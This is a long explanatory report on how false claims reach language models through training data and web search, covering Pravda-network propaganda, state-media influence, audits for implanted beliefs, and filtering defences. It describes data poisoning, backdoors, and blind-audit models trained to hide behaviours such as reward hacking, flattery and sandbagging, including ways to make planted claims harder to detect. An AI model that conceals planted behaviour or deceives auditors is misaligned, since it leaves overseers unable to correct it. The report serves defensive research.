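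Osmanovic Thunström emphasizes training more. She designed the hoax around Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, but she also mentions that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time.

Training is a more plausible route for later answers. By then a real study had also repeated the hoax. In November 2024 the medical journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. The study described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cited a source for it. The journal's editor withdrew the article on 30 March 2026. According to the notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), the reason was three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease,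 and the researchers disagreed with the decision. The preprint server removed the second hoax paper 11 days after the withdrawal.

Training data that ended in 2025 could include the hoax papers and the journal article but none of the news reports exposing them. Asking a model trained on such data about bixonimania, with search switched off, would show whether it had learned the claim.

Osmanovic Thunström invented a university for the hoax's fictional authors because she believed that AI systems rank universities highly as sources. To her surprise, the chatbots also picked up the blog posts. The experiment can't show whether the false credentials helped, because she didn't publish a similar fake disease without the university.

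### A network that may be writing for machines

The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, is a group of hundreds of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, much of it machine-translated. It has targeted more than 80 countries and regions, according to *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Links to the network spread rapidly on Wikipedia and X after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

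The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, counted more than 3.6 million Pravda articles in 2024. It calls the practice "LLM grooming", on the theory that the articles are meant for crawlers and chatbots more than for human readers. One weak piece of evidence for this intent is that the English-language site gives crawlers a complete directory of its pages, which makes it easy to copy. Ordinary news sites also publish such directories to help search engines.

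The network became widely known in March 2025, when NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots. They repeated the network's claims 33% of the time, which Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported as about "a third". Those chatbots are now well over a year old. The figure covers claims that the network had spread, so it doesn't mean that a third of ordinary answers contained propaganda. It also doesn't separate what the models had learned from what they had just looked up.

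### What chatbots found in 2026

More recent tests still find the problem. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) looked at "data voids", subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites were promoting. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims, and Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

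An answer can repeat a claim without misleading the reader, for example by attributing it to the Russian government and adding that nobody has confirmed it. When Claude repeated the claim, it flagged or contradicted it in 60% of answers and presented it as true in 28%. Mistral flagged or contradicted it in 20% and presented it as true in 48%. Answers that presented the claim as true made up about a fifth of all Claude's answers in the test and about a third of Mistral's.

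One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. The researchers say it had not. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence of a takeover to stating it as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and said it could find no independent confirmation. Both models were searching the web, and Claude quoted a Russian news report from 19 July, so these answers are evidence about retrieval, not training.

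In November, StratCom, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, published a much larger study of Latvia's parliamentary election. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google's AI Overviews, and counted how many cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced.

| Language of the question | Latvian election | Swedish election |
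|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 20.9% |
| English | 9.8% | At most 0.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | – |
| Swedish | – | At most 0.6% |

When asked about Latvia in Russian, Gemini cited a hostile source in 57.5% of its answers, Claude in 41.4%, AI Overviews in 20% and OpenAI Search in 16.8%, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*. The wording of the question also mattered. At least one hostile source appeared in 80% of answers to a question about discrimination against Russian speakers in Latvia, compared with 56.7% for a neutral question about minority-language rights.

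These figures are citation counts, and the answers themselves were generally factual. But readers would often have had trouble judging the sources, because only 42 of the 773 answers that drew on certain Russian state media outlets named the outlet in the main text.

### Gaps in coverage or deliberate poisoning?

In September, before the full study came out, StratCom's director, Jānis Sārts, said that someone had most likely poisoned the models deliberately. He told the magazine *Ir* that a similar test in another country had not produced the same pattern, according to bb.lv's Russian-language news story *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается* (2026).

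The published study's findings suggest otherwise. Citations of hostile sources did not increase as the election approached, as they might have if a campaign were targeting voters. Russian-language questions about Sweden's election produced a similar pattern. The Pravda network accounted for only 44 of the 4,531 hostile citations, or about 1%. The assistants cited openly Russian sources, including the foreign ministry and the state news agency Sputnik, far more often. Bergmanis-Korāts and his co-authors conclude that most of the difference between languages comes from how the assistants choose sources.

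This supports sceptics of the grooming theory, who think chatbots repeat propaganda mainly because they search badly or find nothing better. A search in Russian tends to return Russian pages, and Russia has published for Russian speakers abroad for decades. If the sceptics are right, the Pravda network's millions of articles may have had much less effect than their number suggests.

But gaps in coverage can't be the whole explanation. In the Latvian study, hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, where the assistants had plenty of other sources to use. How the search system ranks sources better explains those cases.

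Researchers who worry about grooming reply that an attacker can create a gap in coverage and then fill it. Independent reporters had no reason to write about the capture of Volnoye before Russian sites announced it, so for a time those sites were the only sources on the subject. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes Russia, China and Iran as seeding falsehoods that chatbots then amplify. An attacker who can do this doesn't need to outnumber honest publishers on a well-known subject.

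The citation counts also have little bearing on training, because an assistant might never cite a Pravda page even if its model was trained on thousands of them. The 1% figure is good evidence of how much the network influenced search-based answers in one election, but we can infer almost nothing from it about what the next generation of models will learn.

### What is in the training data

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The later count is far more than the 250 documents that can plant a simple backdoor, though planting a false belief may take many more than that. But each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about 2 billion pages, and developers filter them before training.

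The researchers then tested whether a model had learned such material. They gave Llama 3.1 405B, without post-training, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could write the rest. It reproduced almost word for word the rest of a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

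The same test failed on Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, since models seldom memorise text that appears only once or twice in their training data. The researchers couldn't test the Pravda network this way because most of its articles appeared after the model's training cutoff.

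Chance also affects what reaches models. Websites in Glassbridge, a Chinese influence operation, use JavaScript to load their articles. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so its archive contains empty pages instead. But the same sites also carried press releases as plain text, and Llama could reproduce one in which China's state broadcaster promoted a documentary about the Iraq War.

These tests show that the model memorised the text, but not that it internalised the claims.

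### State media and a model's opinions

Waight, Yang and colleagues tested the training route more directly in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). They collected about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected. They then searched for long runs of the same wording in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset.

More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share rose to between 3.3% and 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. Most of the wording had spread to other sites, where a model that had learned to distrust official Chinese sources would have had little chance of recognising it.

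Commercial models had probably been trained on the text too. When the researchers supplied the first half of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, the models completed 3% to almost 10% of them. Messing, one of the paper's co-authors, later found that newer models complete substantially more of the phrases.

To measure the effect on answers, Waight and colleagues gave copies of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 extra pretraining on Chinese text. One copy trained on government-scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched by subject and date, and a third on a random sample of other Chinese web pages. All the copies then received ordinary post-training in English.

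After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese more favourably to the Chinese government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages answered yes, while the copy trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

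The state controlled both the scripted and the unscripted news, so a general tendency to trust official media can't easily explain the gap. The scripted articles may have been more favourable to begin with. Waight and colleagues also suspect that consistent phrasing makes such material easier to learn, which would fit the earlier experiments in which consistent falsehoods competed well with the truth.

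However, Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text before this, and the extra articles came in a concentrated block at the end of pretraining. They would probably have less effect if mixed with trillions of other tokens. The 80% figure also measures only how often an answer was more favourable, so it could include many small differences.

Commercial models show a pattern that fits the experiment. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. Across 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers, models' answers in the country's language tended to be more favourable to its government where the press was less free.

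This last result is a correlation, and people who write in a country's language may already think better of its government. Censorship could also produce it by removing criticism, even if no one planted any text. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is conclusive but argue that state control of the media best explains all six studies together. They think the influence so far has been largely unintentional.

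Models may be more exposed to false information in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state media articles, found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. Much of what state media publish is true, so this figure doesn't measure falsehood, but it means a government can supply a large part of a model's training data in a language.

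### Imitation encyclopedias and false think tanks

Leaked documents suggest that Russian operators now want to influence AI systems by imitating sources that people trust. Bloomberg's reporters reviewed 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under American, British and EU sanctions for its disinformation work. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and phony think tanks.

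A proposal from April 2026 called for an Armenian site "cloned" from Wikipedia. Its editors would track the most-read pages and insert Russian narratives into them, including invented crimes by a leading politician. According to a plan for Germany, the agency had already created 200,000 web pages. The target was to edit 100 articles a month and use them to "train" six AI platforms a month.

One of the false think tanks, which calls itself the World Center for Strategic Studies, borrows authority from established institutions by rewriting their work. It summarised a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations and added a conclusion, absent from the original, that Europe faces a political and economic crisis.

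Bloomberg confirmed from internet records that 42 websites shown in the files had existed, and European officials believed the documents were genuine. The plans may still not have worked. An agency that depends on government contracts has reason to exaggerate its achievements, and "train" could mean anything from getting pages into training data to making them easy for a chatbot's search tool to find. Baker and Bengani found three Armenian sites of this kind, but the hosting company suspended them in June, about five months after they were created. Baker and Bengani do not report that any model trained on the sites.

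A copied encyclopedia doesn't have Wikipedia's web address and isn't on developers' lists of trusted sources. Developers such as Meta also remove duplicate text before training, which could eliminate many of the copied pages. A lawyer for the Wikimedia Foundation doubted that such copies could last, because they lack the editors to keep them up to date.

Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, was more worried about smaller languages, where AI companies may have too few specialists to spot manipulated sources before training.

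Ruwiki, an openly Russian copy of Wikipedia that began in 2023, has lasted longer than the Armenian sites. Its editors changed pages on subjects that matter to the Kremlin, and it now calls the 2022 massacre in Bucha a "provocation". AI assistants in the Latvian study cited Ruwiki among their sources, so an altered encyclopedia is already reaching users through search.

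## Can auditors find out what a model has absorbed?

An auditor who suspects a particular falsehood can usually find out whether a model repeats it. Finding a falsehood that nobody suspects is much harder, because a model has absorbed millions of facts and the auditor doesn't know which ones to test. The most promising way to find one is to compare the model with an earlier copy, but this works best when most of the new training data is about one subject.

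Training records don't narrow the search much. In the tag experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that you can't tell from the training loss which statements will change a model's answers.

### Ten falsehoods among a million facts

Suppose an auditor lists a million facts that a model might state, and an attacker has planted falsehoods about ten of them. The auditor has a test that catches 90% of planted falsehoods and wrongly flags 1% of everything else.

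True finds: 10 × 0.9 = 9

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. At five minutes per flag, a person would need more than 830 hours to check the whole list.

The same test works well for someone with a short list of suspicious claims. If the list had 100 claims and one was planted, the test would have a 90% chance of catching the planted claim and would raise about one false alarm.

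If the two tests made unrelated mistakes, a second, equally good test would cut the false alarms to about 100 and still flag eight of the ten falsehoods. But both tests may tend to flag true facts that are obscure or surprising, in which case the second would remove far fewer false alarms. Neither test can catch a falsehood missing from the list, such as a false meaning for a word the auditor has never heard of.

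| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can show | Can it find an unsuspected falsehood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | The claim and the right answer | Whether the model repeats the claim | Only by working through a list |
| Indirect tasks | Tasks that depend on the claim | Whether the claim affects the model's work | Only by working through a list |
| Consistency checks | Questions about related facts | How well an answer fits the model's other answers | Only by working through a list |
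| Truth probes | The model's activations and labelled examples | Whether the model represents a claim as it does true ones | Only by working through a list |
| Training-order probes | Activations and examples of known age | Roughly how recently the model trained on a subject | No, but they can shorten the list |
| Before-and-after comparison | An earlier copy of the model | What the later training was about | Sometimes, if that training was narrow |
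| Tracing to documents | The training data | Where a suspicious answer may have come from | No, though one bad document can lead to others |

### Asking the model

An auditor can test a model with a direct question by reading its reply or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the true and false answers. The two tests can disagree. In three model families, Tian and Rizoiu found replies that stated the false capital even though the true one had the higher probability. They found no cases of the reverse, so passing the probability test is weaker evidence than a correct reply that the model hasn't absorbed the false claim.

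Both tests can also miss a partial change. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found that poisoned data in continued pretraining could rewrite facts inside models with up to 7 billion weights without making them fail standard tests of their output. It recommends measuring how strongly a model prefers one answer over another, instead of only checking whether its answer is correct. That would have helped with the capitals whose lead over the false answer had almost disappeared. But the auditor has to choose the competing answer, and an auditor who doesn't suspect that the false answer is Berlin may compare Paris only with Rome.

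Indirect tasks can reveal falsehoods that direct questions miss, but they require many more prompts. The capital-guessing game used 25 boards per country, with seven questions per board and a complementary version of each question, for a total of 350 prompts per fact. The direct probe used five. Testing a million facts with the game's method would take 350 million prompts, and someone would first have to design a suitable task for each kind of fact.

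### Checking related facts

If a model has learned a fact well, it should also get related facts right. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, turned this idea into a score:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is the share of a model's sampled answers to the main question that are correct, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for m related questions. Suppose a model always answers the main question correctly and gets three related questions right 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. Its score is 1 × (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3), or about 0.71.

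The researchers assembled 2,000 facts, each with about eight verified related facts. They selected facts that a model answered correctly in all 30 samples, then tried to change its answers by showing it either other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer or misleading documents. When the model saw other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy across four models fell by 11% to 19% for the most consistent 35% of facts, and by 23% to 29% for the least consistent 35%. A model that gives the same correct answer every time can therefore still switch easily to a wrong one.

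This experiment is about robustness, and all the facts in it were true. A low score may mean only that the model knows little about an obscure subject. Calculating the score also requires the correct answer, and an auditor who has that can already tell that a planted answer is wrong.

To search for unknown falsehoods, an auditor would have to look for contradictions in a model's answers, such as placing the French capital in Berlin but the French parliament in Paris. This should work best on claims planted carelessly, for example through paraphrases of a single story, which Slocum and colleagues tested. Varied documents spread a claim further through the model's answers and would leave fewer contradictions.

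Someone who controls the training can also make an answer harder to change. Xu and colleagues taught a model 100 facts it had got wrong, using a method that rewards giving the same answer in different contexts. Under pressure, the model answered correctly 60.6% of the time, compared with 33.4% after training with the best ordinary method they tried. They warn that rewarding consistency in this way could also protect false information from correction.

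### Reading the model's activations

A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones measures what the model treats as true, so it is poorly suited to finding a falsehood that the model has thoroughly absorbed. Slocum and colleagues found this with standard probes. Such a probe is more useful for checking whether a model that states a falsehood also treats it as true.

The researchers included true planted claims in the examples for their stricter probe, so that it couldn't succeed just by recognising synthetic documents. When they left those claims out, the probe caught more of the false claims about events before the model's knowledge cutoff, but it still missed every one about later events. A probe that detects odd training documents is a problem for research on belief, but it might be useful to an auditor, since an unusual origin is a reason to check a claim. However, real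 planted text may not share the unusual features of the researchers' documents, and the auditor would need known examples to train the probe.

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) addresses a similar problem for models whose weights someone has edited directly. Its classifier labels each fact in a pool as edited or original, using either full access to the model or only its output probabilities. A real user wouldn't know any of the edits in advance, so the paper also tests whether a classifier can work on a model whose edits are unknown. Someone still has to supply the pool of facts, and a large pool brings back the problem of false alarms.

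A probe that finds nothing is weak reassurance, as the failure to recover the tags in the tag experiment showed.

### Can an auditor date a planted claim?

Models carry some record of when they learned things. The probes in *Fresh in memory*, described earlier, distinguished the people a model had trained on first from those it had trained on last with over 90% accuracy. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had trained the model on six groups of people in turn. When they averaged its activations for each group, the six averages lined up in the order of training along one direction in the model's internal space.

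The direction was similar in four training runs with different data, which suggests that it already existed in the pretrained model. If so, an auditor might find it by training a copy of the model on some new facts, then use it to estimate when the model learned older ones. The researchers suggest trying this on pretraining data but have not done so.

The record is only a rough guide to when the model saw something. When the researchers trained the model again on an old group, that group moved to the recent end. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of five also made it look more recent. After 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together, the probes' accuracy fell to about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. When the groups were mixed from the start, the probes did no better than guessing. Developers normally shuffle pretraining data, so auditors might find no distinct date for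 a falsehood scattered through it.

It might be much harder to tell when a model learned a new falsehood about Charles Darwin, who appears throughout the training data, than one about somebody it had never encountered. The researchers trained a model in two stages that covered the same people but used different questions about them. Probes could identify which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and further mixed training removed even that ability. The stronger signal seems to belong to the person rather than the individual fact.

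Dating would be most useful when an auditor suspects a particular late stage of training. Suppose 10,000 of the million candidate facts come from that stage, including all ten planted falsehoods. A probe that is right 90% of the time would mark 9,000 of those facts as recent, along with 99,000 older ones. If the two tests make unrelated mistakes, applying the original test to these 108,000 facts would give about 1,080 false alarms and eight real finds. The auditor would have roughly a tenth as much to check, but most of the recent facts would still be true.

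An auditor who has found one planted claim could also look for others that the model learned at about the same time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ask whether a model that discovered one implanted belief could identify the rest in the same way. They suggest that developers could look for ways to make implanted beliefs seem older. An attacker who controlled the training could use the same methods to hide planted claims from an auditor.

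### Comparing a model before and after training

An auditor who has an earlier copy of the model can look for what changed instead of starting from a list of facts. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both copies on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and subtracted one copy's activations from the other's over the first five tokens of each sample. Translating the average difference into words produced terms related to the finetuning, such as "culinary" for a model trained on the false baking claims. When they amplified the difference and added it to the finetuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its finetuning documents.

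The researchers gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been finetuned to do. Twenty of the models had absorbed false facts. With five chances to question the models, the agent identified the general subject or purpose for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 chances. The details were harder to find, and the first agent scored at least four out of five for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent. Still, knowing only that the training was about baking would narrow a million candidate facts to perhaps a few hundred.

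However, the method depends on narrow training. When the researchers mixed the 40,000 synthetic documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages, none of the agents averaged more than two points. Slocum and colleagues still planted strong beliefs in a much larger model using the same mix. Planted text would make up a far smaller share of web pretraining data.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to make a finetuned model describe its own changes. They finetuned thousands of copies of a model, each on a known subject, and used them to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They attached the adapter to new finetuned copies and asked what each had been trained on. In tests where a secret code controlled whether a copy talked about its subject, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter. Without it, answers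 to the same question scored 1.21, and answers to 20 other questions scored 1.38.

In a second experiment, each copy trained on 100 invented news stories about one event, and an adapter recovered the headline that connected them. This is closer to finding absorbed claims. But an adapter trained for either experiment was essentially useless in the other, so adapters would need much broader training before an auditor could use them on a model with unknown changes.

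Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, developed a comparison that needs only the outputs of the two models. They studied finetuning attacks that make a model insert chosen content, such as the name of an animal, whenever it does a particular task. The audit has two steps:

1. Give both models the same prompts from 141 kinds of task, compare the probabilities they assign to each next token, and keep the three tasks where these differ most.
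2. Sample replies on those three tasks and look for words or phrases that recur in the finetuned model's replies but never appear in the original model's. If one turns up in at least 60% of the replies, flag the model as poisoned.

The second step is necessary because harmless finetuning also changes a model's predictions. Across 216 poisoned models, the audit effectively located the targeted tasks and detected the inserted content, and it raised few false alarms on clean models. Detection was better where the attack had worked better.

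A planted fact would usually escape this audit. If a model has absorbed the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, that temperature won't appear in 60% of its replies to cooking questions, let alone in a general writing task. The targeted task also has to be among the candidates. This is the same limitation as needing a list of facts, though 141 tasks are much easier to cover than a million claims.

### Tracing an answer to its documents

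Once an auditor has a suspicious answer, they can look for its source in the training data. Searching for exact wording is the simplest method, but it can miss paraphrases. Comparing gradients, as described earlier, could in principle also find differently worded documents that made the answer more likely. But doing this for every document in a web-sized collection would take an enormous amount of computation, and the model's weights have changed since it trained on most of those documents.

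Sun and colleagues point out that methods for finding suspicious training examples need access to the training data. Outside auditors seldom have it for commercial models. Tracing an answer to its source also can't show that the answer is false, since true answers have sources too. Tracing is mainly useful because it might lead from one false answer to others. If the false meaning of bgn came from a hijacked encyclopedia page, the auditor can check everything else from the same editor or website.

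### What blind audits have found

In a blind audit, researchers give a model a hidden behaviour and ask auditors to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) tested human teams on a model that secretly pursued reward hacking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. It also cites an exercise in which auditors without access to models' internals could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming on tests.

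Four teams and one objective are too few to give a reliable success rate, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from synthetic documents describing it. They also trained every model not to admit to its behaviour.

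The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, forced openings or invented user messages, one at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Many forced openings written by a second model | 51.6% |
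| Many invented user messages from varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Many text completions from varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools needed no access to the model's internals. One of them, text completion, gives the model the start of an ordinary document to continue, outside the chat format. The agent rarely used this tool well on its own, and didn't use it at all in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The agent did much better when a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts.

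Whether internal access helped depended on how the target had been trained. For models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, five tools that used internal access raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, which penalised confessions directly, the same tools made the agent slightly less successful. Sometimes a tool produced the right clue but the agent didn't follow it up. In other cases, such as the attempt to make models more honest, the tool made models confess to faults they didn't have.

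Some of these results are encouraging for anyone looking for false beliefs. Models trained on documents were the easiest to audit. The agent succeeded on them more than 80% of the time when it had batches of text completions, even after the stronger training against confession. A planted falsehood would also normally enter through documents, and its author usually couldn't train the model to hide it.

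But each of those models had trained on 40,000 documents about a single behaviour, so a random completion had a good chance of touching on it. An absorbed falsehood may appear only when somebody asks about one particular subject. Questioning the model about its flaws won't reveal the falsehood either, because the model presents it as ordinary knowledge. An auditor can recognise excessive flattery without looking anything up, but has to know the right baking temperature to recognise a wrong one.

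The scoring was also more lenient than it should be in a search for false beliefs. The agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, and every model in the benchmark had something to find. A blind audit for false beliefs would need to include clean models and count false alarms. It would also need to plant only a few falsehoods among a lot of ordinary training data, without telling the auditors which subjects to examine.

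## What could reduce the risk?

Auditors can seldom find a falsehood that nobody suspects, so developers have good reason to keep falsehoods out of the training data or to limit their effect. A falsehood may be an honest mistake, a claim that someone repeats across thousands of pages, or a claim on a trusted site that someone has taken over. The last kind is the hardest to deal with, because most defences favour the features that made people trust the site.

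### Filtering by quality

Pretraining data is too large to verify in full, so developers usually remove duplicates and leftover menu text, then choose among the remaining pages by quality. Some use a simple classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia or another respected source (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*). Others have a language model grade pages. For the open dataset FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 rated about 410,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings scored the rest. The dataset keeps only pages that score 3 or more (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond URLs*).

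Such filters can remove much crude repetition, but a page can sound educational and still be wrong. In 2026, OpenAI exposed a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose website might well have passed them. Its operators had copied 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI examined, according to Censor.NET's *OpenAI has blocked Russian network that was using ChatGPT to spread disinformation*. Much of the copied material came from genuine academic papers. The site also published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. Removing duplicates might have eliminated the copied material but kept the index, which was original.

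Filtering can also leave a model dependent on relatively few sites. In the filtered dataset that Gao and colleagues used, 0.2% of web domains supplied about 42% of the data. Some of that imbalance probably comes from the web itself. Each of those domains supplied roughly 1,000 documents or more, and 250 malicious documents can plant a simple backdoor. Anyone who takes control of one of these sites gets past the filter and may get many documents into the training data. To keep every site below 250 documents, a developer would have to discard about three-quarters or more of what the largest sites supply.

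### Leaving out whole subjects

A developer can also remove a subject from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biological knowledge related to weapons. They searched the documents for listed terms before training models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped about 8% of the pretraining documents, all those with at least two of the terms. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final part of the training data and restored the harmless ones.

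On one of the two main tests, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities did not suffer. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had withstood less than a tenth as much training.

This approach is less useful against false information because it removes true and false statements together. Removing all text about France, for example, would keep a model from learning that the capital is Berlin, but also from learning that it is Paris. If a false statement about a removed subject does get through, the model may have learned nothing that contradicts it.

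The filtered models could still answer questions about the missing subject when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company could use this to give only trusted users access to a sensitive database. A similar approach might help with facts that need frequent correction, such as drug doses. The developer could leave these facts out of the training data and have the model look them up in a database that pharmacists maintain, so that one correction would apply to every later answer.

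The researchers also added false biology to the training data, hoping to make the model harder to retrain. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the model's test scores. They suspect that their documents, which a language model had rewritten one at a time, did not form a coherent false account.

Filtering seems to work less well on attitudes than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. They suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. A developer could therefore probably filter out claims about an invented disease, but not a view repeated on thousands of sites, such as a favourable opinion of a government.

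Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that selective trust may be a reason to leave information about how developers evaluate and monitor models out of training data. Filtering might work for a description of a particular safety test, because that is precise knowledge. But a model with a search tool could still find the description, and a capable model could still guess that an odd situation is a test.

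A strict word filter also creates a new opportunity for sabotage. If a crawler collects readers' comments along with an article, someone could post two forbidden terms under an accurate article and have the whole page removed.

### Labelling documents with their source

Web crawls record each page's address, but developers usually train only on the text. Metadata conditioning adds the address back. In Gao and colleagues' version, each document in the first 90% of training starts with its web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org. The training loss excludes the domain, so the model learns to use it without learning to write it.

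The last 10% of training has no addresses, because the finished model must answer questions without them. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3% across ten tests, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. With the final phase included, a 1.6-billion-weight model scored 56.7% after 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to do as well, so training with addresses took a third less data.

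Replacing each domain with a random string worked equally well, so the model needs only a label showing which documents come from the same place, not a recognisable name like Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to favour useful sources, which would be a form of selective trust. Or the labels may only help it organise what it learns, without any judgment of quality.

Later studies found the benefit less dependable. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with full web addresses added matched one trained on 100 billion ordinary tokens, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Without the examples, the model with addresses averaged 46.9% and the ordinary one 46.7%. Labels for a page's broad topic or rough quality score did not help, and the researchers could not reproduce the gain from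 Gao and colleagues' method. In *Beyond URLs*, more detailed quality scores and topics sped up training, but adding a quality score to the address brought no lasting benefit.

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) suggest why prompt length matters. They trained small models on strings of symbols from several artificial grammars, some with labels identifying the grammar. Given the first five symbols of a string, a model trained without labels completed it correctly 81% of the time, while one trained with full labels never did. With 25 symbols, the two did about equally well. The model trained with labels had relied on them and had not learned to identify a grammar from a few symbols. Many factual questions are short, so the same weakness could matter for a chatbot.

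The closest result to selective trust comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models on biographies of invented people. One-eighth of the text was about people who appeared 100 times each, and the rest was about a much larger group who rarely appeared more than once. Including the second group reduced how much the models learned about the first by a factor of up to 20. When the researchers put a special token before each biography of someone in the first group, the reduction was only a factor of two. They argue that domain names would similarly let a model learn which sites are rich in knowledge.

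The junk in that experiment was useless, but it didn't contradict anything. The useful biographies stood out because their facts kept recurring. A propaganda site can also repeat the same claims on thousands of pages, so labelling pages by domain might help the model learn those claims.

Source-aware training instead uses labels to let a model cite the document from which it learned a fact. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, gave each of 100,000 documents about invented people an identifier and repeated it after every sentence. They then finetuned a 1.1-billion-weight model to answer questions with a citation. On documents for which it had seen no example citations, the model answered 88.8% of questions correctly. Its first-choice citation was the correct document for 47.3% of those correct answers.

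Repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80% longer, and the researchers suggest using them only for reliable sources such as Wikipedia. If someone had falsified a Wikipedia page, the model would cite a respected source for a false claim. But a reader who followed the citation might find that editors had since corrected the page.

None of these experiments tested whether labels help a model resist planted falsehoods. They measured how quickly a model learned, how well an address in the prompt could steer it, or whether it could cite a document. The closest test was TruthfulQA, one of ten used by Gao and colleagues, which covers popular misconceptions. Adding addresses raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but training on additional ordinary data instead raised it to 37.8%.

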